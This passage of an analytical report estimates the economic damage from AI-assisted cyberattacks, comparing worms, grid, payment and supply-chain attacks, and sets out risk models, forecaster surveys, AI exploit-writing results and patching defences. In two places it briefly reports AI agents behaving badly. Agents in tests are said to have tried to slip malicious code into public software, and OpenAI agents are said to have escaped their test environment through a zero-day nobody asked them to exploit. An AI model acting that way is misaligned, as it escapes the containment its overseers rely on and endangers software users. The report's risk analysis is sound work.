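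The assumption that one update could reach so much of the payments industry is also doubtful. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* acknowledges that most companies in the industry run their own software and may share few dependencies. Strict standards also separate consumer payments, stored data and lending between banks, so an attack with systemic effects would have to be "extremely sophisticated". Real attacks have been much milder. When attackers repeatedly hit New Zealand's Kiwibank in September 2021, customers could not get into their accounts, but the bank lost no data or money.

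The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* compares the scenario with the worst case in the British government's National Risk Register, an attack on one financial network that the government gives only a "remote chance" of happening. The Lloyd's scenario requires several unprecedented attacks to succeed at the same time on separate systems run by different organisations. The Record's reporter also notes that the hackers divert funds after banks have supposedly lost the ability to clear payments. Lloyd's has a commercial interest here, since its market writes more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance.

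There are still good reasons to worry about payments. Aldasoro and colleagues describe a financial system that depends on long chains of proprietary and open-source software and outside suppliers, which suggests more shared weak points than Lloyd's assumes. They add that disruptions can be hard to detect and reverse. Files encrypted in an attack are obviously damaged, but a bank whose records are subtly wrong may not know which backups to trust. Lloyd's expects the world economy to take until the third year to recover fully.

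The $3.5 trillion figure therefore suggests that an attack on payments could be worse than a worm, but it is weak evidence that one is likely to be. Even a tenth of that loss would be more than double the $150 billion at the top of Halstead and Righetti's range for a worm released today. Lloyd's does not estimate deaths.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best evidence on what happens when millions of computers fail at once comes from an accident on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart properly. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and banks stopped processing transactions.

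CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update crashed about 37 times as many machines as WannaCry infected, and in much less time. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. A worm has to find its victims one by one, but a software supplier already has a direct connection to every customer. To use that connection, an attacker first has to get malicious code into the supplier's updates. Russia did this in 2017, when it spread NotPetya through updates to the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc, so NotPetya was an attack on shared software as well as a worm.

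Recovery was quick compared with recovery from a worm that wipes data. CrowdStrike published a fix within hours, and about 99 per cent of its customers' machines were back online within ten days, although technicians had to work on many of them by hand. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the damage at more than $5 billion, while Johansmeyer prefers $1.7 billion. Divided among the 8.5 million affected machines, that is $200 to $640 each. The higher figure is probably too low, because the $5 billion estimate, from the insurer Parametrix, covers only the largest American companies, while the machines were all over the world.

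The CrowdStrike outage still cost far less per machine than the $2,600 to $2,800 in CyRiM's scenarios, most likely because the files on the crashed computers were intact. If an attacker had used the same update to wipe the computers, CyRiM's figures would put the damage at $22 billion to $24 billion. Halstead and Righetti's figure of $17,000 per machine for NotPetya would put it at about $145 billion. That total is probably too high, but CrowdStrike's customers resemble NotPetya's biggest victims more than they resemble the average firm in CyRiM's model.

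An attacker would also make recovery harder. CrowdStrike knew what it had done, told everyone how to undo it and had no reason to interfere with the repairs. A hostile update could lie dormant until it had reached the backups, and customers might hesitate to install a fix from the supplier that had just sent them malware. The outage is therefore a good guide to how widely a failure at one supplier can spread, but recovery from a deliberate attack would take much longer.

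### Shai-Hulud

A worm can also spread through shared software. Programmers build much of their work from free packages that other people maintain, and most JavaScript packages come from an online library called npm. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread there. It stole login details from programmers who had installed an infected package, then used those details to publish infected versions of packages that those programmers maintained. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second version in November infected hundreds more and in some circumstances deleted the user's files.

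Shai-Hulud spread without an elite exploit because programmers trust one another's packages and install updates without reading the code. It is the best real-world evidence that a harmful worm may not need such an exploit. AI could plausibly help with attacks on shared software sooner than with attacks on the grid, since agents in recent tests have already tried to get malicious code into public software.

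Shared libraries also give defenders an advantage. GitHub, the company that runs npm, could remove infected packages for everyone at once, while nobody has similar control over infected computers in thousands of hospitals and offices. But the removal did not help people who had already installed a package and had their passwords stolen. Shai-Hulud's main purpose was theft, so its damage is hard to compare with NotPetya's.

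### If encryption in current use failed

In late 2026, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use led US officials to urge a faster move to newer systems, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The effects of a failure would depend on which part of cryptography failed. If the methods that keep information secret broke, an attacker could read private messages, including old ones that somebody had recorded. The result would be espionage on an enormous scale, much of it undetected, and a count of economic losses would include little of the harm.

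Other methods produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that an update really comes from the company that made it. If these methods were broken, an attacker could pass off malicious software as a genuine update without breaking into a supplier. Banks would also struggle to tell real instructions from forged ones. Restoring machines from backups would not be enough, because every device that relied on the broken method would need a replacement method, which some old equipment cannot use. Such a failure would make worms, supplier attacks and payment fraud easier at once, so it makes little sense to rank it beside them as a separate disaster.

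### One method applied to nine kinds of attack

These comparisons combine figures from researchers who used different methods. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a single method to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, including ransomware attacks by established criminal groups and attempts by states that are second-tier cyber powers to disrupt infrastructure.

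The expected yearly damage from each kind of attack is the product of four estimates: how many attackers would attempt it, how often each would try in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. The chance of success was estimated by dividing each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

Murray and colleagues first used threat intelligence and past cases to make estimates for attackers with little or no AI. They then estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that reached a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. For one of the nine kinds of attack, nine cybersecurity experts made these second estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the rest, language models played the part of experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible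 values. Finally, the team used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values from each expert's range, to show how uncertain the totals were.

In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. Systems able to do every task in the two tests would increase it much further. AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more, and none of the four numbers accounted for most of the increase. Expected damage can still rise sharply because it is the product of these numbers. If AI raised each of them by half, expected damage would be about five times as high.

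AI helped most with getting into a system, running code there and causing the final damage. An elite exploit does the first two, so the result fits Halstead and Righetti's view of where a worm's author needs help. But many other attacks involve the same steps, which suggests that the added danger from AI would not be unique to worms.

The method suits frequent attacks better than rare ones. Criminals attack thousands of firms with ransomware every year, so estimating the number of attempts is reasonable. A worldwide worm or a national blackout might happen once in decades, so the main question is whether anybody succeeds at all. A second worm using the same flaw would also find fewer vulnerable machines, so its damage would not simply add to that of the first.

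Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The simulated experts agreed closely with the human ones about probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts also disagreed widely with one another on these quantities, and the disagreement grew as the AI system became more capable. The finding that AI helps attackers in most of the nine cases is more reliable than any ranking of the cases. Models have also improved greatly since the study, so its estimates for the more capable systems are probably more relevant now.

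### Where a worm is worse and where it is milder

The table compares the four kinds of disaster. Most of its entries on deaths and several on how much AI would help are judgments, because nobody has published estimates that cover all four.

| | Data-damaging worm | Attack on the US power grid | Attack on payments | Attack through shared software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible loss | $10 billion to $150 billion | $100 billion for a week without power for 100 million people | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion in Lloyd's scenario, probably too high | $22 billion or more if the CrowdStrike update had wiped data |
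| Worst case so far | NotPetya, up to about $10 billion | Hours without power, in one region or city | Brief outages at single banks | NotPetya again; by accident, CrowdStrike, $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion |
| Deaths | Possible, mainly through hospitals | Perhaps thousands in bad weather | No estimate; probably few direct deaths | Possible, mainly through hospitals |
| Time to recover | Weeks; some data lost for good | A week in the scenario; much longer if large transformers need replacing | Until the third year | About ten days if data survive; weeks if not |
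| Who could do it | States now; criminals or individuals if exploits become easy to get | A handful of leading states | Probably leading states | States and skilled criminal groups |
| Main obstacle | An elite exploit | Coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets | Breaching several separate systems at once | Getting into one trusted supplier |
| How much AI would help | A great deal if it can write elite exploits | Little until agents can run large operations | Uncertain | Substantially, in finding flaws and deceiving maintainers |

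At about $10 billion of damage, a worm is a greater concern than a grid attack. One worm has probably already caused that much damage, while the worst known grid attack caused less than a thousandth of that. At $100 billion, a grid attack would be deadlier than a worm but much harder to carry out. The damage would also be harder to undo, because a worm's victims can restore files from a surviving backup, while a destroyed large transformer has to be replaced.

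Worms differ most from the other attacks in who might become able to launch them. If AI removes the need for rare expertise in exploits, thousands of individuals might be able to release a worm, rather than only a few states, and some of them would have little to fear from retaliation. A state that wants to black out another country has to consider retaliation. It can also choose its target and stop, whereas the NotPetya worm damaged companies in its makers' own country. An attack through a software supplier is the most similar to a worm on most of these measures, and a worm delivered in a trusted update could reach the supplier's customers and then spread beyond them by itself.

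On the evidence so far, none of the four comes close to meeting the strictest definitions of catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reserves the term for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the social and political global order. A months-long blackout or the extreme version of Lloyd's scenario might qualify. A worm would probably have to cause one of these to qualify, for instance by corrupting the records that banks use to settle payments.

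## How likely an attack is and how much AI adds

Only states now seem able to release a worm as damaging as NotPetya. Whether AI changes that depends on who could build such a worm with its help and how many of them would want to. Halstead and Righetti estimate both for five classes of attacker, then consider what would happen if AI could write elite exploits.

### GovAI's risk model

The classes run from hobbyists (TA1, short for threat actor level 1) to the most capable states (TA5). For each class, Halstead and Righetti estimate *willingness*, the chance that at least one member would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if it could. They also estimate *capability*, the chance that a randomly chosen member could build one with a year's work. Capability has two parts, writing an elite exploit and doing everything else the worm needs, and they multiply the chances of the two. The chance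 that a class launches a worm in a given year is then:

p = capability × willingness

The table shows their median estimates. The numbers of attackers are rough guesses by the people they surveyed. The last column, which is not theirs, multiplies the medians in each row.

| Attackers | Number | At least one is willing | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Chance of an attack in a year |
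|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (TA1) | 1 million | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Lone professionals (TA2) | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.007% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs (TA3) | 100–1,000 | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% |
| Capable states, such as North Korea and Iran (TA4) | 10–50 | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Leading states, such as the US, China and Russia (TA5) | 5 | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

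The chance that a class does not attack is 1 − p. Multiplying these figures for all five classes gives the chance that nobody attacks, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that somebody does:

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The figures in the table give a 4.2 per cent chance of a worm each year, or one worm about every 24 years. This is less than the sum of the five classes' chances, which double-counts years in which two classes attack. Leading states account for two-thirds of the risk and other capable states for nearly all the rest. Individuals are very willing to attack but contribute almost nothing because they can't write the exploit.

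The expected annual loss is the chance of an attack in a given year multiplied by the damage. At a chance of about 4.2%, the expected loss would be about $420 million a year if a worm did $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya may have. It would be $6.3 billion a year if the damage were $150 billion, the top of Halstead and Righetti's range. Their own calculation uses Monte Carlo simulation, and the results typically span a factor of ten to a hundred.

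History suggests a frequency higher than 4.2 per cent a year. Two data-damaging worms have each cost at least $1 billion since 2009, from which Halstead and Righetti estimate a chance of about 13 per cent a year and an expected loss of around $1 billion. But both worms used exploits from the same leak. If they count as one episode, the rate is one in 16 years, or about 6 per cent a year, which is not far from 4.2 per cent.

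The formula is exact only if the classes act independently, and the leak shows that they don't always. North Korea and Russia attacked within seven weeks of each other because the same exploits had become available to both. An AI model that anyone could download would help every class at once, so worms might arrive in clusters, with quiet years in between. Halstead and Righetti estimate the loss from only the first worm, since they don't know whether it would lead to better security or to imitators. If worms came in clusters, their estimate would leave out much of the damage.

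### Who would want to release a worm

Willingness to attack is easiest to judge for individuals, because there are so many of them. Some hackers want to show off or cause havoc, others have political aims, and the risk of prison has not deterred them all. Halstead and Righetti count four to nine worms from 1998 to 2005, or roughly one a year, that individuals seem to have released to cause widespread destruction. The people they surveyed were nearly certain that some individual would be willing to attack.

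Only two of the worms from those years damaged data, an average of one every four years. At that rate, the yearly chance that an individual would release a data-damaging worm is nearer 25 per cent than 85 per cent. There are probably many more skilled hackers now, which would raise the chance.

Criminal gangs have more to lose from releasing a worm than from a targeted attack, because a worm reaches more victims but also attracts far more attention from the police. The Ukrainian group behind Conficker built a botnet of about 10 million machines and then hardly used it, because the worm had become too notorious. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it arrested members of DarkSide after the attack on Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Gangs also have to negotiate with their victims, which is easier with a few rich companies than with a million people.

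Halstead and Righetti therefore put the chance that such teams would be willing to attack at 4 per cent a year. The median expert in their survey said 60 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, said 90 per cent. This disagreement matters for AI because, if AI made every such team capable of building a worm, the yearly chance of an attack from this class would be 4 per cent on Halstead and Righetti's estimate and 90 per cent on the median superforecaster's. The class also includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, which might not care about arrest, although none is known to have released a major worm.

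Among states, Halstead and Righetti worry most about North Korea. Sanctions give it a reason to raise money through crime, and few of its computers are on the open internet, where a worm could reach them. But WannaCry earned it very little, while it made $81 million from one theft from Bangladesh's central bank and stole up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025. A worm could also damage China, which gives North Korea aid and accounts for most of its trade.

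Leading states could release a destructive worm but usually have no motive to. It might spread back and hurt them or their allies, as NotPetya did, and other governments tolerate spying far more readily than destruction. An elite exploit is therefore worth more to leading states for espionage. War could change this, but missiles often work better, and Russia has not released another worm like NotPetya despite years of war in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 0.4 to 4 per cent yearly risk of war between leading states, based on forecasting platforms, and a 20 to 50 per cent chance that one side would then use a destructive worm. Multiplying these gives a 0.1 to 2 per cent yearly risk of such an attack.

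The experts they surveyed were much more pessimistic, with a median of 35 per cent for leading states and 57 per cent for states like North Korea. Putting all the experts' medians into the formula gives a 38 per cent chance of a worm each year, and the superforecasters' medians give 26 per cent. The experts' figure for leading states implies that one would release a data-damaging worm about every three years, which is hard to reconcile with Halstead and Righetti's count of one in 26 years. Only four experts answered these questions, so one or two unusual answers could have moved the medians a lot.

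### Whether exploits are the main obstacle

Prices are some of the best evidence that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers who buy exploits and resell them to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one, while a ready-made program for encrypting or wiping files costs about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti argue that if even a small share of the world's hobbyists could write elite exploits, the supply would be large enough to make the price collapse. Instead, one broker's highest offer has more than doubled since 2019.

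An exploit that sells for a high price may cost less to make. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost the NSA between $180,000 and $910,000 in salaries and overheads, assuming that one to five people worked on it for a year. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, but a successful criminal gang could. The work may also be harder now, because attackers would probably have to chain three or four exploits together to do what EternalBlue did alone.

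In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 to anyone who could take over its Android phones knowing only a phone number and email address, but it received no valid entries in six months. Halstead and Righetti also looked for elite exploits among the zero-days that investigators have caught attackers using. They found four from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025, and attributed none to hobbyists or ordinary lone professionals. They used an AI model for the search and nobody outside has checked it, but the pattern fits the prices.

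One of those cases also counts against the theory. In 2021 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a chain of exploits in Microsoft's Exchange email software to attack tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft considered the flaws suitable for a worm, but no major worm followed. Owners had patched about 80 per cent of the affected servers within ten days of the fix's release, which left little time to build one, and the people who had the exploits early wanted to use them for spying. A usable exploit evidently does not always lead to a worm, even if the worms of 2017 needed one.

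Survey respondents thought that writing the exploit was harder than the rest of the work for attackers at every level. But the median expert gave hobbyists and lone professionals about a zero per cent chance of doing the rest, even if they already had an exploit and a year to work.

On the table's figures, how much AI raises the risk depends heavily on whether it can do the rest of the work as well as write the exploit. If AI gave lone professionals a 25 per cent chance of writing an elite exploit and nothing else changed, their chance of launching a worm would be 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7 per cent. The total for all attackers would rise from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent a year, an increase of about 40 per cent. If AI also did the rest of the work reliably, the professionals' chance would be 21 per cent and the total about 25 per cent, nearly six times the original total.

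Halstead and Righetti think that an AI system good enough to write elite exploits would probably be good at the rest of the work too, since both depend on general programming skill. That seems right, because the models that have improved most at writing exploits are general-purpose ones, and nobody has built a model that can write exploits but not ordinary software.

### The missing number of attackers

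Those calculations probably still understate the danger from individuals. Capability is the chance that one randomly chosen member of a class could succeed, while willingness is the chance that at least one member would try. Multiplying them treats the class as if it contained only one would-be attacker.

Suppose each lone professional has a 2 per cent chance of being able to build a worm (25 per cent of 8 per cent). If one of them is willing to try, the chance of an attack is 2 per cent. If ten are willing, it is about 18 per cent, and if a hundred are, it is about 87 per cent. This class may have 100,000 people, so a hundred would be only one in a thousand.

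Halstead and Righetti avoid this problem by assuming that everyone in a class has the same ability. The 2 per cent is then the chance that the whole class can do it, regardless of how many people are in it. This is reasonable for the present, when almost no individual can write an elite exploit, but it fits badly with a scenario in which only a quarter of the class can. They say in a footnote that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

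The omission has less effect on leading states, since there are only about five of them. Most of the attackers added by such AI would be individuals, so the omission leads to an underestimate of AI's contribution when a world with such AI is compared with a world without it.

### Worms without elite exploits

The risk model also leaves out worms that the GovAI study's reviewers warned about. They suggested that a worm might not need an elite exploit if it changes itself, combines several weaker exploits, or relies on some action by the victims.

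History gives the suggestion some support. By Halstead and Righetti's own classification, 12 of the 17 major worms since 1998 used no elite exploit, including two of the four that damaged data. Nearly all of the 12 spread by email, which filters now stop most attackers from using, but the Shai-Hulud worm and Guan's experimental worm are evidence that worms can still spread in other ways.

No worm of these kinds has recently done damage comparable to NotPetya's. The evidence therefore supports the claim that an elite exploit is what attackers lack if they want to repeat 2017, but it is much weaker for worms in general. If AI makes other kinds of worm practical first, a company that tests its models only for elite exploits could get its warning too late. Halstead and Righetti accept that these worms might call for different warning thresholds.

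### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them about $700 each on average. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded to the first wave, in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts responded to the second, in December 2025 and January 2026.

Respondents first read a 16-page version of the study with its probability estimates removed, so that the estimates would not influence them. They then estimated the risk in 2026 under two conditions. In the baseline, AI did not improve further. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled 25 per cent of moderately skilled hackers (the lone professionals in the table) to write elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that anyone could download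 the model and that it had no safeguards.

Under that second condition, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41 per cent, 3.5 times the implied baseline of about 12 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 15 per cent, three times the implied baseline of about 5 per cent.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts, baseline | Experts, with AI | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with AI |
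|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more | 12% | 41% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The damage figures look too high. Halstead and Righetti call the baselines implausible because they are about ten times what one would expect from the record since 2009. Smaller worms cannot explain the gap, because a few very large outbreaks should account for most of the damage.

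The same respondents' answers on $10 billion worms fit the historical record much better. From those answers, Halstead and Righetti calculate a baseline loss of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters. The two sets of answers probably differ because of extreme scenarios. When respondents estimated total damage, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about a one-in-a-thousand chance to losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That chance adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly loss. People are also poor at telling a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and confusing the two can change the expected loss by billions of dollars.

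The relative increases are more useful than the dollar totals. A respondent who overstates the damage from worms will overstate it both with and without AI, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio. Both groups' estimates of the risk were three to five times as high with AI on both questions. The risk model, which relies on separate estimates of capability and willingness, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in the expected damage from the first worm.

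Even the estimates of relative increase come from very few people. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the study. The respondents could not discuss their answers. Nobody can check the forecasts for accuracy, because they depend on another study that never took place. The 41 per cent is an estimate of what would follow from a particular advance in AI, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether that advance has happened.

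### What current models can do

In the body of the study, the median expert expected AI to meet the condition in 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2030, but the summary gives 2031 and 2029. Respondents answered in the summer of 2025, when models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. In the Transformer article from that period, Schneier said the results of early attempts to have AI break into a network on command were "not zero, but they're not great".

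Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview less than a year later, on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model only months old. The researchers tested both models on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test environment lacked some of a normal browser's protections, so not all of these exploits would have worked on a real user's computer, but the improvement is still very large.

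Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is the most relevant public evidence for the survey's condition about what people of moderate skill can do with AI. But these engineers worked at the company that built the model, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how many others tried and failed.

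In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's skill a step change. They were most concerned that it could combine partial exploits into complete attacks. This ability bears directly on Halstead and Righetti's argument, because the need to chain several exploits is one reason elite exploits have become so expensive.

All of those results come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its models looking impressive. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, largely supports the company's claims about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about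 three months ahead. Some commentators had judged the two models equally good, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations, including ones that used Mythos Preview to check their software, reported 262 per cent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had promised them and other partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were searching much harder. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

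AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos Preview completed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. The technology reporter Tom Quinn points out that AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

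In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by finding and exploiting a zero-day, which the security company ReversingLabs notes was in Artifactory, a commercial product for storing software packages. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Artifactory. By August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities.

Halstead and Righetti compared Mythos Preview's published exploits with their four conditions for an elite exploit and found none that met them all. One came close because it worked remotely without any action by a user and gave full control of the machine, but it affected FreeBSD, which runs on only a small share of servers. It fell short because of the software researchers chose to examine, so the result is weak evidence about the model's limits.

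Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found dozens of flaws, though the worst could only crash a machine. On GovAI's scale, a lone professional has up to $10,000 for an operation and a team of ten has up to $1 million. A search like this would be slightly too expensive for the professional but easily affordable for the team.

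Models can also write exploits by studying a patch, which shows attackers what the vendor has fixed. In one test, Mythos Preview wrote basic exploits for 18 of 21 flaws that Microsoft had recently disclosed in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. In 2017, WannaCry appeared two months after the patch for the flaw it used, even though the attackers had a finished exploit from the NSA.

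Halstead and Righetti say that their condition has not been met, because nobody has publicly released a model like Mythos Preview without strong safeguards. They cannot rule out that such a release would meet it. They describe the survey's dates as conservative, which is an understatement, since the exploit-writing skill that respondents expected around 2030 seems to have largely arrived in 2026. Nobody has yet run the study described in the condition, which would give moderately skilled hackers an unrestricted model for three months. That study would be better evidence of the present risk than another round of forecasts.

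## Defences in software and networks

AI models that can write exploits make worms more likely, but how far a worm spreads still depends on the machines it reaches. Vendors can fix flaws before release or patch them afterwards. Organisations can keep vulnerable machines off the internet, segment their networks, disconnect infected machines quickly and keep backups that malware can't reach. None of these measures works everywhere, so defenders need to combine several.

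### Removing flaws before release

Vendors search their code for flaws before they sell it, and design programs so that any flaws they miss are harder to exploit. Windows 10, which WannaCry is not known to have infected, is the best example from 2017. Halstead and Righetti attribute its resistance to features that block common exploits, stronger protection of the kernel (the core of the operating system), and antivirus software that used machine learning.

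The main evidence for this comes from Microsoft, which wanted its customers to upgrade. Windows 10 users may also have installed the March patch sooner than others, so some of the benefit could have come from patching instead of design. A Microsoft report from 2020 suggests that 90 per cent of patches reached Windows 10 machines within a week.

AI has made the search for flaws much more productive. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, but Mozilla fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the AI model Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model.

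It isn't clear that such a search ever ends. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the rate at which people find new flaws in a program with a simple formula:

new flaws per week = C × t^(−α)

Here t is the number of weeks since the search began, C is the rate of discovery at the start, and α measures how quickly that rate falls. For simple automated testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, α is between 2 and 4, and the finds stop within months. For people competing for rewards from vendors, α is about 0.4. If they started at six flaws a week, after a year they would still find more than one new flaw a week, and after ten years one every two weeks.

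If AI systems search as inventively as people do, attackers could keep finding flaws that the vendor missed. Lohn and Jackson therefore think a fast search is better than an inventive one for cleaning up a program before release, because it soon finds most of the flaws it can find. They accept that every program has a finite number of flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the jump in Firefox fixes will last or fade as the flaws run out.

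### Patching

To fix a flaw in a program already in use, the vendor has to write a patch and users have to install it. Writing the patch rarely causes the delay. In Lohn and Jackson's data, a patch already existed for 78 per cent of flaws when they became public, and their fitted curve implies that about half of the remaining patches followed within ten days. Installing was much slower. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch, with a range of 15 to 268 days depending on the program.

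More recent figures show faster patching but are incomplete. Microsoft said in 2021 that 80 to 90 per cent of Windows patches were in place within a month. During the attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software that year, owners patched more than 92 per cent of servers within 23 days, but they were responding to an emergency. Firms that hire testers to attack their systems took a median of 112 days to fix serious flaws in 2017 and 37 days in 2025.

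In 2026, Gunnar Hellekson, an executive at the software company Red Hat, estimated that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. Red Hat had just announced a large patching project with IBM, so it had an interest in the problem looking serious. But the estimate is plausible, because big companies run old programs as well as Windows.

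The last column of the table shows how long it would take to protect three-quarters of machines if the same share of the unpatched machines got the patch each day. Under that assumption, protecting three-quarters of them takes twice as long as protecting half.

| Machines | Patching speed | Days to reach three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Various programs, 2008–14 | Half after about 100 days | About 200 |
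| Windows, 2021 | 80–90% within a month | 18–26 |
| Exchange servers, 2021 | 80% after 10 days | Under 10 |
| Fortune 500 companies, critical flaws, 2026 | More than 40 days on average | At least 55 |

Halstead and Righetti assume that owners of widely used software install 90 per cent of patches within two weeks to three months. They say good current data are lacking.

Patching is slow because some machines can't go offline for an update, and many organisations won't install one until they know it won't break anything. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed that their caution has some basis.

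Lohn and Jackson modelled the race between patches and exploits. In their model, the share of machines open to attack at any moment is the share without the patch multiplied by the chance that somebody has written an exploit. With the older data, that share peaks at 41 per cent after 55 days and is still 8.5 per cent after a year. Cutting only the patch-writing time to zero made little difference, whereas cutting only the exploit-writing time to zero left every machine open at the start. Installing patches five times faster helped a great deal in both cases.

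These figures are old and cover only the minority of flaws that became public before a patch existed. Instant exploits were hypothetical in 2022, when the best evidence was a 2017 finding, cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), that professionals took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. Mythos Preview has since written a basic exploit within 31 minutes of a patch's release, so instant exploits are now much less hypothetical.

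### How many machines have to be immune

The reproduction number from the spread model gives the share of machines that have to be immune before a worm dies out. If each infected machine would infect R others when every machine was vulnerable, and a share p of machines is immune, each will infect only R × (1 − p). The outbreak shrinks if this is below 1, which means:

p > 1 − 1/R

If each infected machine would infect four others when none are immune, more than three-quarters of machines (1 − 1/4) must be immune for an outbreak to shrink. At 70 per cent immunity, each infected machine still infects 1.2 others and the worm keeps growing. At 80 per cent, each infects 0.8 others, so an outbreak that starts with 100 machines adds 80, then 64, and so on, and ends at about 500.

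A worm that arrives long after the patch is therefore much easier to stop. WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch. At the patching speeds Microsoft reported in 2021, owners would have patched 96 to 99 per cent of machines by then, enough to stop even a worm that would otherwise spread from each infected machine to 14 others. Five days after the patch, only a quarter to a third of machines would be protected, and a worm with a reproduction number of four would still spread from each infected machine to about three others.

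The formula holds only if a patch always works and unpatched machines are evenly spread. Patches don't always work, and NotPetya used stolen passwords to enter patched machines. If 80 per cent of machines have a defence that works nine times in ten, only 72 per cent are immune, which is below the threshold in this example. Unpatched machines also cluster in places such as hospitals with old equipment, where a worm can spread even when the share of immune machines worldwide is well above the threshold.

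### Keeping machines out of reach

A worm can't infect a machine it can't contact. WannaCry searched the internet for Windows computers that accepted file-sharing connections from unknown computers, which few office computers need to do. A firewall that blocks such connections would have stopped the worm at the edge of the network, even if the computers inside were unpatched. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged leaders to patch faster and reduce the number of systems that attackers can reach.

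This does not stop a worm that arrives by a route the organisation has to keep open, as NotPetya did through Maersk's accounting software. Email is another route, and AI may make it more dangerous. Lohn and Jackson estimated the chance that an attacker gets someone to click on a malicious message without anyone reporting it. The chance was at most 28 per cent for an ordinary campaign, and 84 per cent if AI wrote every message as persuasively as a person who had studied the recipient. It fell back to 28 per cent if automated filters also improved enough to catch a quarter of the messages.

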